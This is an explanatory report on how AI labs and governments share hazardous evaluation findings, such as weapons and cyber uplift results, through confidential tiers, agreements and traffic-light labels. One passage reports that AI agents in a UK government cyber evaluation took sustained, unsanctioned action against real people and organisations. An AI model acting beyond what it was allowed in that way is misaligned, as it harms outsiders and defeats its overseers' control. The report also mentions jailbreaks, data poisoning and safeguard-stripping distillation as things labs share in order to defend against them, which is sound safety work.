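# Confidential channels for sharing hazardous AI assessment findings among labs and governments

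## What a hazardous finding is and who needs to hear of it

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They and several governments test those models for the ability to help people cause serious harm. Occasionally a test shows that a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems that a country depends on. Such a result is worth sharing with rival companies, which may be about to release models with the same ability, and with officials, who may need to prepare for it. But a full account could also help an attacker, so between 2024 and 2026 companies and governments set up confidential channels for these results: an agreement among rival developers, testing arrangements with government bodies, work in classified settings, and exchanges between allied states.

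A hazardous finding is a test result, or a detail behind it, that could itself help someone cause the harm being tested for.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can seriously help someone cause grave harm. The cheapest kind is a written exam. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists question sets on laboratory biology, virology and human pathogens, along with tests of whether the model can design and troubleshoot an experiment. Meta uses the scores to judge whether the model could put medium-impact chemical and biological weapons within reach of people with low or moderate skill, or high-impact biological weapons within reach of people who are already highly skilled.

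Exams are easy to repeat, but they measure the model alone, and most of the worry in biology is about a person using the model. Other evaluations therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the model than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares definitions of uplift and finds that the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the British government's testers mean help to bad actors with real-world harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

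Question-based tests and laboratory trials can give very different impressions of how much AI helps novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions answered at a computer from about 5% to over 17%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). So few people finished that the size of any effect is very uncertain: the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a large reduction as well as a doubling. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is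 a poor guide to what newer ones can do, though it is a better guide to how far a good exam score can be from success in the laboratory.

For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, testers usually assess only written plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had 527 non-experts write attack plans in the role of an invented attacker with a fixed budget. Some used an unreleased model and others used a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. The nuclear scenario concerned smuggling material across a border, so it tested only part of what a nuclear weapon would take. Across the four CBRN domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the experts judged between 19% and 69% of the model's instruction to be at expert level. But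 the model made people's plans materially better than public tools did only in the radiological domain. An impressive answer from a model is therefore weak evidence that it adds anything to what a search engine offers.

Cyber evaluations often have no human participant, because the model can carry out the attack itself. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's tester of frontier models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. Newer models are well ahead of that generation. In September the testing firm Irregular had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attack real software and hardware, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records success on 39% of the hard challenges, against 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model succeeds in a test on real products,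 the tester may have a working attack on something that people use.

### Thirty against fifteen

In a hypothetical study, a developer recruits 200 people with no specialist training and randomly splits them into two groups of 100. Everyone attempts the same task, a harmless stand-in for one stage of making a weapon. One group can use the developer's new model, while the other has only web search. In the group with the model, 30 people finish the task, compared with 15 in the other group.

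The uplift is 30% minus 15%, or 15 percentage points. Another 200 people would have given a somewhat different figure, and the standard error says how different:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 0.058

Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of 0.15 gives a 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.264, or roughly 4 to 26 percentage points. The model helps about 4 more people in every hundred complete the task at the bottom of that range, and about 26 more at the top. A government might reasonably be unconcerned by the first figure and call an urgent meeting about the second, and the trial doesn't show which is closer to the true effect.

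Testers could also disagree about whether the result counts as positive. If the model made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Taken as a single measure, the result meets Gupta and colleagues' two numerical conditions, which are significance at the 5% level and a gain of at least a tenth of the scale. It does not meet the stricter 0.5% level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims.

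The 15-point figure may also be too low. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that people in the comparison group may see AI-written text through their search engine or use a commercial chatbot after hours. Either would help the web-search group and shrink the measured gap. A larger uncertainty is that nobody in the trial made a weapon, so somebody has to judge how closely the stand-in task resembles making one.

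### What in the finding is dangerous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard", which he defines in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that comes from spreading true information. He distinguishes several forms, and the invented trial contains at least three of them.

The plainest kind of hazard is what Bostrom calls a data hazard, where specific details create the risk. The developer has the chat logs of the 30 people who succeeded, which contain the questions that drew useful answers and the answers themselves. An idea hazard needs no such detail. Bostrom observes that merely showing something to be possible can make someone more likely to try to repeat it, and the bare statement that a model doubled the success rate of untrained people comes close to such a demonstration. An attention hazard arises even when every fact is already in a library. An attacker has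 many routes to choose from, and a table of the steps where the model helped most would shorten the search.

Deleting the chat logs makes the finding less dangerous but does not remove the danger. The headline number is probably the least dangerous part, since anyone who follows AI already suspects that models can help with biology or hacking. Each detail about how a model helps adds to the danger, but another tester would need those details to repeat the trial.

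Ordinary product data is rarely hazardous in this way. If a company publishes how well its model translates Portuguese, the worst likely result is that a competitor learns something. Bostrom calls this a competitiveness hazard. Evaluation results carry this hazard too, because they reveal how good an unreleased model is. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is keeping a result quiet for the public's safety or for its own advantage.

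Evaluation results are also easy to misread. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous conversations, and Gupta and colleagues tested a model before its release, when Amazon had not yet added protections against what they found. Such results describe what a model can do if its safeguards fail or if someone steals it and removes them, but the version on sale may refuse the same request.

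### What each recipient could do with it

Other frontier models may well have the same ability, and a rival developer can find out in days whether its own does if it has the stand-in task, the scoring rule and some idea of the questions that worked. If its own novices also go from 15 to 30, it can respond as Amazon did to the radiological result, by training the model against the problem, updating its content filters and running the test again before wider release. With only the headline number, it would know to look but not much about where. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share sensitive findings through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. The FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names "capabilities of concern" as one of the agreement's three subjects,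 and the invented finding would fall under it.

A government tester can give the same task to models from several companies to learn whether a problem affects one firm or the whole industry. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, does this work. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) called it by a new name in November, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A government tester can also see things that a rival company cannot. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It can also pass a warning to parts of government where the developer has no contacts.

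The developer and a general AI tester may both be unable to say what 15 points on a stand-in task means for a real weapon, but a weapons expert might be able to. The result matters little if the task stands in for a stage that any determined group could already manage, but it is alarming if the task stands in for the stage where past attempts have usually failed. To judge this, the expert needs to see the task and where people got stuck. The expert may be unable to explain the verdict afterwards, because governments classify much of what weapons experts know. In the United States, CAISI convenes such experts in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names experts from Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the National Security Agency among its first members, and more than ten agencies took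 part by May 2026.

An allied state's population uses the same models, but the state usually has no legal authority over the company that made them. A warning would let it prepare its health service or network defenders, and if it has its own testers, it can check the finding and share its own assessment. UK AISI describes informing policymakers in Britain and in allied governments as part of its job. In July 2026, it published a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. An ally can prepare without seeing the chat logs, but it will ask for much more information if it wants to repeat the trial.

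The public includes attackers as well as hospitals, software maintainers, companies that sell laboratory materials, outside scientists and legislators. Most of these others could act on a finding's conclusion without the supporting details. OpenAI published roughly that much on August 7, 2026, when its tests of Astra, then an upcoming model, suggested an unusual ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The company gave no test tasks or scores, and it promised further testing with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations. Outsiders could take precautions based on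 the announcement but could not check it. Official testers might provide that check, though in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the American unit as having stopped publishing its research.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Passing on a finding is easy to confuse with reporting an accident. The Frontier Model Forum's brief, which dates from May 2026, separates three activities that people often treat as one:

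| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between many parties | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight by authorities | Containment and repair |
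| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The 30-against-15 result belongs in the first column because nobody has misused the model, and the purpose of telling others is to prevent misuse. If the developer releases the model and a stranger gets past its safeguards and obtains the same help, that could be an incident, and a law or an agreement might require the company to notify an authority. Closing the stranger's account, fixing the safeguard and finding out what else got through would count as response.

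The forum wants the three kept apart because sharing is voluntary, and a company will say less next time if speaking up in a confidential group triggers a duty to report to a regulator. The forum also argues for defining reportable incidents narrowly, because too many minor reports would make the serious ones harder to notice, and it would leave near-misses to voluntary sharing. Its members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions whether or not the argument is right. The argument about candour still seems sound. It is less clear that near-misses should be left to voluntary sharing, since those may be the cases a company least wants to mention.

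A test meant to produce findings can also cause an incident. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, UK AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute, which normally receives reports of problems from others, had to publish its own incident report and tighten the security of its testing.

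## Deciding what to publish, what to share in confidence and what to withhold

A developer with a hazardous finding seldom has to choose between publishing all of it and publishing none. The finding has parts, and some would help an attacker far more than others. A company can announce that a model crossed a danger threshold and still keep back the transcripts that show how. Most results come apart into seven pieces:

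| Part | What a malicious reader gains | What an honest reader loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Confirmation that the model is worth trying | Any reason to prepare |
| Score | An idea of how much the model helps, and which model helps most | The size of the problem, and whether it is growing |
| Threshold | Very little | A way to tell whether the score is alarming, or whether the company has moved the line |
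| Method | A hint of which steps experts consider hard | Grounds for believing the result |
| Test items | A list of the hard steps, sometimes with a marking key | The chance to test another model, or to judge how closely the test resembles the real harm |
| Model's answers | The help itself | A check on the grading |
| Elicitation techniques | A way to get the same help from the same model | Assurance that testers saw the model's best performance |

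Elicitation is how testers draw an ability out of a model. They may remove its refusals, train it further on relevant examples, connect it to tools or let it try many times. These methods can be nearly as useful to an attacker as the model's answers, since anyone with the same model can apply them and ask new questions. But readers need to know the methods most when the result is reassuring, because a low score is no evidence of safety if the model kept refusing or had ten minutes for a task that needed ten hours.

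### How true information does harm

Bostrom sorts information hazards by the form in which the information travels and by the harm that results. The forms include specific data, general ideas, attention drawn to a subject, templates that people imitate, signals that reveal something about the sender, and vivid wording that stirs a reader more than a dry account would. With weapons-related test results, the harm is nearly always what he calls enemy hazard, where an opponent learns something and becomes more dangerous, so form is the more useful guide to sorting them. The test items are data hazards, like the chat logs, and the method is mostly an attention hazard.

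Bostrom illustrates the idea hazard with the nuclear bomb. After the first explosion, other governments could start their own programmes knowing that the effort could succeed. How far this applies to an AI finding depends on who can use the model and how surprising the result is. An attacker could learn the same thing by querying a model that is already on sale, so the announcement saves him little time. He cannot use an unreleased model, but a rival state learns from the announcement what it could aim to build.

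Concealment can also backfire, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. Bostrom recalls that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A developer that reports biology results for every model and then drops one row draws careful readers' attention to the missing result.

Secrecy also blocks defenders, an objection Bostrom takes seriously. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because ignorance is often the greater danger. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people inside a culture of secrecy gain status from what they know. Kantrowitz also argued that openness makes a country better off even in purely military terms, at least in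 peacetime.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the objection to a proposal for sorting biological data into security levels, similar to laboratory safety levels. The scheme might have restricted much of the early research data on the new coronavirus just when laboratories around the world wanted it.

The objection is strongest when nobody can list the defenders in advance. In early 2020, for example, no committee could have named all the groups whose work would matter. The objection is much weaker when a handful of companies can fix the flaw, since a confidential message can reach everyone who needs it. Hazardous AI findings include both kinds of case. A gap in one developer's content filters has essentially one defender, but a general rise in what novices can do with AI concerns thousands of hospitals, laboratories and suppliers, most of which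 need only the conclusion.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) applies this kind of sorting to biology. It reflects the early thinking of the forum's member companies after discussions with experts. It starts from the rule that information should go to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will not create an information or attention hazard.

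Tier 1 is for the public. It contains the research question, the branch of biology, the general type of test, the participants' expertise, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. Developers should report results in full for public benchmarks, which are question sets that anyone can already obtain. For any benchmark, they should give one sample question with dangerous details removed.

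Tier 2 information goes to trusted networks, which may include government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators. They get the full threat model (a detailed account of the feared attack), the in-depth method, the detailed interpretation of the results and a general description of the elicitation techniques. If the threat is very large, the forum would keep even the full threat model mostly private.

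Tier 3 is for the few who can act on the most dangerous details, such as the model's developer, the company deploying it, the evaluator and national security agencies. It covers training data, private datasets and specific weaknesses in a specific model. News of a weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Until then, Tier 2 recipients can learn that someone found a way to exploit a model, but not which model or how. The forum cites misuse, attention hazards and commercial secrecy together as reasons for restricting training data.

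Many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but the Frontier Model Forum found too little agreement to put these in Tier 1. It suggests that developers could instead publish the hours spent on elicitation, or a general principle such as the use of tools. This seems a fair compromise when a test has found a dangerous ability, but it is a poor one when the test has found nothing, because readers cannot tell from the number of hours whether testers spent them well.

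Eight of the 18 categories in the guidance can change tier depending on the result. When a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, some experts want more openness about everything, partly because there is less to hide and partly because outsiders should be able to check a safety claim. When a model crosses a threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level, so the public would learn most about the least worrying models.

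A thin report can also become a signal in Bostrom's sense, since anyone who has read the developer's earlier, fuller reports can guess why this one is short. A developer could prevent this by choosing the public fields before the test and filling in the same ones whatever the result, but it would then publish less about harmless models too.

### What system cards disclose

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that system cards help build public trust and let third parties review the methods of AI evaluation, which is still a young science. System cards are also the best evidence of what developers choose to publish and what they withhold.

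Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The two are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable and looser ones on Mythos. The card describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new kinds of weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold but judged, with some uncertainty, that it had not reached the higher one.

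Anthropic also published the model's scores. The model got 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It got 0.58 on virology questions that include images, against an expert average of 0.221. The company included the scale experts used to rate the model's help, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The median rating from the biology experts was 2, and one chemistry expert gave the model a 0.

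Anthropic withheld the virology tasks, the model's answers and the expert-rated weapons scenarios behind these numbers. It described elicitation mostly in general terms, noting for example that several scores came from an earlier version without safeguards. It was more specific about a test of RNA design, reporting that the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the small units of text that models process). An outsider can therefore ask whether the model had as much to work with as the 57 people who had attempted the challenge.

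The card also describes the model's failings in this field, including overoptimistic plans and mistakes that take expertise to catch. An attacker might learn from this to check the model's answers. But these failings are Anthropic's main evidence that the model falls short of the higher threshold, and if the card left them out, readers would have to take that conclusion on trust.

Anthropic named four tests of cyber abilities (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym) and compared the model with earlier ones on them. In August, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It said it wanted to be open with the public and security specialists about a possible shift. In a later update, OpenAI promised more detail about its tests in the system card at launch and said it planned to give the most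 advanced cyber functions to a group of testers first.

By September 3, OpenAI had dropped the hedge and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026), also the opening part of the system card, that Astra met the threshold. That finding is a clear idea hazard. But OpenAI released the model that same day, so attackers would soon have found out by trying it, and the August warning had given defenders almost four weeks' notice. Keeping the finding secret until release would have had little benefit, because the secret would have lasted only a month, and defenders would have lost that month to prepare.

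Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as a group and includes a section on the scope of the redactions. Marking redactions is better than removing text silently, because readers can at least see that something is missing and ask who has read the full text.

### A precedent from DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft began to study whether AI could defeat those checks. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) that open-source software could redesign proteins of concern so that the screening tools did not reliably detect them. The team also developed fixes that greatly improved detection.

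The team handled the flaw as computer security researchers do, keeping it secret until a fix was in place. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a small group at the workshop acknowledged the problem first. The team then worked in confidence with partners for ten months on ways to probe and repair the screening tools. DNA-synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers helped distribute the fixes, and the team delayed publication until they were widely used. The paper appeared in *Science* on October 2, 2025, about two years after the project began.

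By then the conclusion was safe enough to print, but the details could still have helped someone evade screening. The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint. The team sorted its data and code into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to critical software, and placed them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

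Researchers who want the restricted material apply to IBBIS with their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then judges whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist and whether the research is relevant. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. The arrangement includes provisions for lifting the restrictions when the risk subsides and for passing the material to another trusted organisation if IBBIS cannot continue. An endowment funds it in perpetuity. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

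*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) has already used the same arrangement. It reports the overall performance of four of the repaired tools in tests, with the providers numbered instead of named. Anyone who wants the supplementary data must apply to IBBIS.

Gatekeepers can apply similar criteria to software. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the security nonprofit NTI, proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk, with criteria for users' legitimacy and guidance on verifying their identities. Publication provides no comparable basis for overseeing what people do with a tool after they get it, but NTI says managed access does.

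An AI developer could copy much of this, but two things that helped in the DNA case are often missing. The screening tools could be fixed, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download, from the people who already have it. The researchers also let an outside body with no product to sell decide who got access. By contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply to the company's own verification programmes for the less restricted version of its model. A company may judge such requests well, but it has a commercial interest in the answer. Requiring an affiliation also favours established institutions over a capable researcher working alone.

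### Sorting the thirty-against-fifteen result

If the model in the hypothetical trial is still unreleased and the developer is working on safeguards, the result could divide like this:

| Part | Who receives it | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Everyone, at once | State a risk level and the broad field, without the stage of weapon-making |
| Score and its interval | Rivals and governments now, everyone at release | The exact number helps few defenders before then |
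| Threshold | Everyone | Publish it before the trial, so that nobody can quietly move it |
| Method | Everyone, in outline | The link between the task and a real weapon goes only to trusted experts |
| Task and scoring rule | Rival developers and government testers | They need both to test other models |
| Chat logs | The developer's safety staff and government weapons experts | Others can act without them |
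| Elicitation techniques | A general account for rivals and testers, exact prompts for those repairing the model | The hours spent and the use of tools can be public |

When to publish the score is debatable. The Frontier Model Forum puts high-level findings in Tier 1, and a developer could reasonably publish the score at once. Whenever the developer publishes it, they should include the interval of 4 to 26 percentage points. A bare claim that the model "doubled" novices' success would be less accurate and more tempting to an attacker.

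Giving rivals the task also goes slightly beyond the forum's default, which is to keep private datasets in Tier 3. However, the forum accepts that sharing them through trusted networks can sometimes be worthwhile. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the forum has since used its confidential agreement to develop evaluation datasets and plans to share tools that are too sensitive to publish.

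If the result had been 16 against 15, the developer could publish more about elicitation, and would have good reason to, because readers would want to know whether the testers had tried hard enough. The task would be no safer to publish, because it represents a hard stage of making a weapon whether or not this model helps with it.

### Withholding too much and leaking by accident

Organizations usually withhold too much because they treat a whole report as if it were as dangerous as its most dangerous part. A company that withholds everything because an appendix contains chat logs also hides the sample size, the threshold and the interval, which are of almost no use to an attacker. Companies also have an incentive to withhold, because everyone can see who published a detail that someone misuses, but if a hospital is unprepared because nobody warned it, hardly anyone will trace the failure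 to a report the hospital never saw. Officials deciding what to classify have much the same incentive.

Leakage tends to happen when a company clears each detail separately and forgets that readers can combine them. Suppose the developer divides the making of a weapon into five stages, labels them A to E, and publishes the model's uplift at each, which is by far the largest at C. A month later, one of its outside testers presents a conference slide that names the five stages in order. Each disclosure looks harmless, but together they form the table of most useful steps that the developer had decided to withhold. A job advertisement, the release notes for a new content filter or a sample question with one word blacked out could also reveal what a stage is.

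To catch this, someone has to compare each proposed disclosure with everything already public, including what testers and partners have published. That check fits naturally into expert review before publication, which the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* requires for its own material on biological threats. But a reviewer who looks only for leaks can find a reason to withhold almost anything. A developer can guard against that by asking for a written reason for each part it withholds and a date for reviewing the decision.

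## How rival developers share findings

Once a developer has decided to give rivals its task and scoring rule, it needs a safe way to send the material. If an engineer emailed it to a friend at another company, no rule would govern who sees it next or whether the friend's employer may use it to improve a product. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the main attempt so far to set such rules between competitors.

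### The agreement of March 2025

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its founding mandate included building secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers from the member firms spent about a year deciding what rivals could share and arranging legal protections. Meanwhile, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on threats, the forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. Both companies were publishing the material anyway, so this tested the contacts between firms more than their willingness to share secrets.

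Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that all members were party to the voluntary agreement. The information they share must fall into one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, where someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. Members can share who might be behind an attempt, how it works and what technical traces it leaves.
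- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

The 30-against-15 result is a capability of concern. If an outsider later finds a prompt that gets the same help past the developer's filters, that prompt is a vulnerability. A group that tries to steal the model is a threat.

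The Frontier Model Forum says it deliberately kept the channel's scope narrow so that the teams who build technical fixes get information they can use. The channel doesn't cover other real problems, such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice.

### Nine permitted uses

The agreement also limits what a company may do with information it receives. In May 2026 the forum published the nine permitted uses. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the invented trial.

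| Permitted use | What a rival could do with the finding |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of the kind of user who would seek this help |
| Safe development of models | Create artificial training examples that teach its model to refuse |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if someone obtains the help |
| Model evaluations | Run the stand-in task on its own model |
| Safeguards | Strengthen its filters against the questions that worked |
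| Safety research | Study why models help at this stage and not at others |
| Safety guidance | Change its internal rule on when a model needs more protection |
| Monitoring and detection | Watch for similar requests in live traffic |
| Vulnerability assessments | Look for the same gap in its own systems |

Suppose a rival receives the task and a general account of the elicitation, in which the model was given a planning tool and many attempts. The rival runs the task on its own model, finds the same ability and trains the model to refuse. The agreement allows both steps. The rival's product team then notices that the planning tool makes the model much better at ordinary laboratory work and wants to put the tool in a paid research assistant. The agreement doesn't permit this, even though the product may be harmless, because every permitted use must serve safety or security. The rival also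 may not move up a launch because it has learned how good the sender's unreleased model is.

The ban on using a finding to time a launch would be very hard to enforce. Staff who learn that a competitor is ahead cannot forget it, and an executive who approves an earlier launch is unlikely to write down the reason. A company can keep the finding inside its safety team, but that team usually helps decide when models are ready for release. The forum has not said publicly how it would detect violations or what happens to a member that breaks the limits.

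### What the members say they have exchanged

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had successfully shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should respond to dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. In May the forum called the first year's results promising and said shared information had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

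The forum has published no count of exchanges and no measurement of their effect. Outsiders can't tell whether members trade findings every week or have done so a handful of times. There are good reasons to keep the contents secret, but a yearly total for each category would hardly help an attacker.

Nearly all the published examples concern flaws and defences. The forum's statement seems to cover capabilities of concern as well, but the forum has given no example of a company telling its rivals that an unreleased model had crossed a danger threshold. Such an example might be too hazardous to publish, or companies might rarely share findings of this kind.

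The best-known exchange became public in April, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were sharing information through the forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies often do this with their own models, but it becomes adversarial when somebody does it on an industrial scale against the provider's terms, for example by opening many accounts and harvesting the replies. Each provider sees only the accounts on its own service, so sharing information can reveal a pattern that one company would struggle to spot alone.

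The companies do this work partly for safety. As Meserole explained to Congress, distillation copies the original model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the copy is then released openly, anyone can misuse it without interference. The companies also have a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying their products. A company that reports a copyist reveals little about its own progress and gains help against a common opponent. The distillation work is therefore decent evidence that fierce competitors can pass operational data through the forum, but weak evidence that any of them would report a dangerous ability in its own next model.

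The forum plans to open the channel to more participants. In February it announced plans for a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was exploring ways to share with governments. Sharing with governments seems overdue. Meserole testified that policymakers had been relatively unaware of how fast AI's cyber abilities were growing, although the trend had been visible for nearly two years. Several developers had their own voluntary contacts with the US government during that time, but these evidently weren't enough to keep policymakers informed.

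### How an exchange runs

The forum says it has built legal and technical systems for confidential exchange but has not published the procedures. Cybersecurity teams have shared sensitive warnings for decades, and their practices suggest what a working exchange between AI developers needs.

Sharing between rival developers starts with a named contact at each company, because a warning sent to a general inbox may sit there for a week or reach the wrong people. The contact needs enough authority to get a test run quickly, and a deputy for when they are away. Before sending anything, the developer should remove launch dates, prices and customer names, which the recipients don't need and antitrust law may forbid rivals to discuss.

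The sender then labels each item to show how widely it may be shared. The usual labels in cybersecurity come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a standard maintained by an international association of incident response teams. The Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center uses it to control who gets its reports, as Visner (2026) told Congress in April. The right-hand column again applies the labels to the invented trial.

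| Label | Who may see the item | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | A conversation about which stage of weapon-making the task represents |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The task and scoring rule |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | Advice for businesses that run the model on their own systems |
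| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community | General advice on strengthening filters |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The published risk level |

The choice between the two amber labels matters more here than in most industries. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing to so many businesses that permission to tell "clients" could be very broad. A careful sender would use the strict version for almost all technical information.

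A label restricts who can see an item, but not how they use it. Someone who obeys TLP:AMBER+STRICT could still give the task to colleagues who build products, so the forum also needs its list of permitted uses. The labels are also a convention, and they legally bind a company only if it has signed a contract that says so.

If a recipient wants to share a finding more widely than its label allows, perhaps with an outside laboratory that runs its biology tests, it asks the sender first. Both sides keep a record of what they sent, to whom, when and under which label. If a developer later discovers a mistake in its scoring rule, it can use the record to see whom to tell. The record also narrows the search after a leak and can help the companies show that they did not discuss prices. But it would also show a thief who holds which findings, and a court might order a company to hand it over, so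 it should describe each item without repeating the hazardous details.

Recipients should also reply. The developer in the hypothetical trial doesn't know whether its model is unusual, and five answers from rivals would settle that better than another trial of its own. The forum's public descriptions include no duty to reply, though trusted contacts may well reply out of courtesy.

### Sector sharing centres and the planned AI-ISAC

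The older model for this kind of cooperation is the Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a hub where the owners and operators in one sector, such as water, finance or health care, pool information about threats. Since 2023, the Space ISAC, a well-developed example, has run a watch centre in Colorado Springs that combines data from members, partners and open sources. It has also announced hubs in Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain, which would let it monitor space systems around the clock.

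A developer that reports a dangerous ability is describing something it built, which is more awkward than a bank telling its ISAC about a criminal's attack. A test task for a dangerous stage of weapon-making could also stay hazardous for years, whereas the internet address behind an attack may be useless in a week. ISACs are therefore a good source of labels and procedures, but their success is limited evidence that AI developers will volunteer bad news about themselves.

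In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. The center would let AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about dangers such as autonomous malware.

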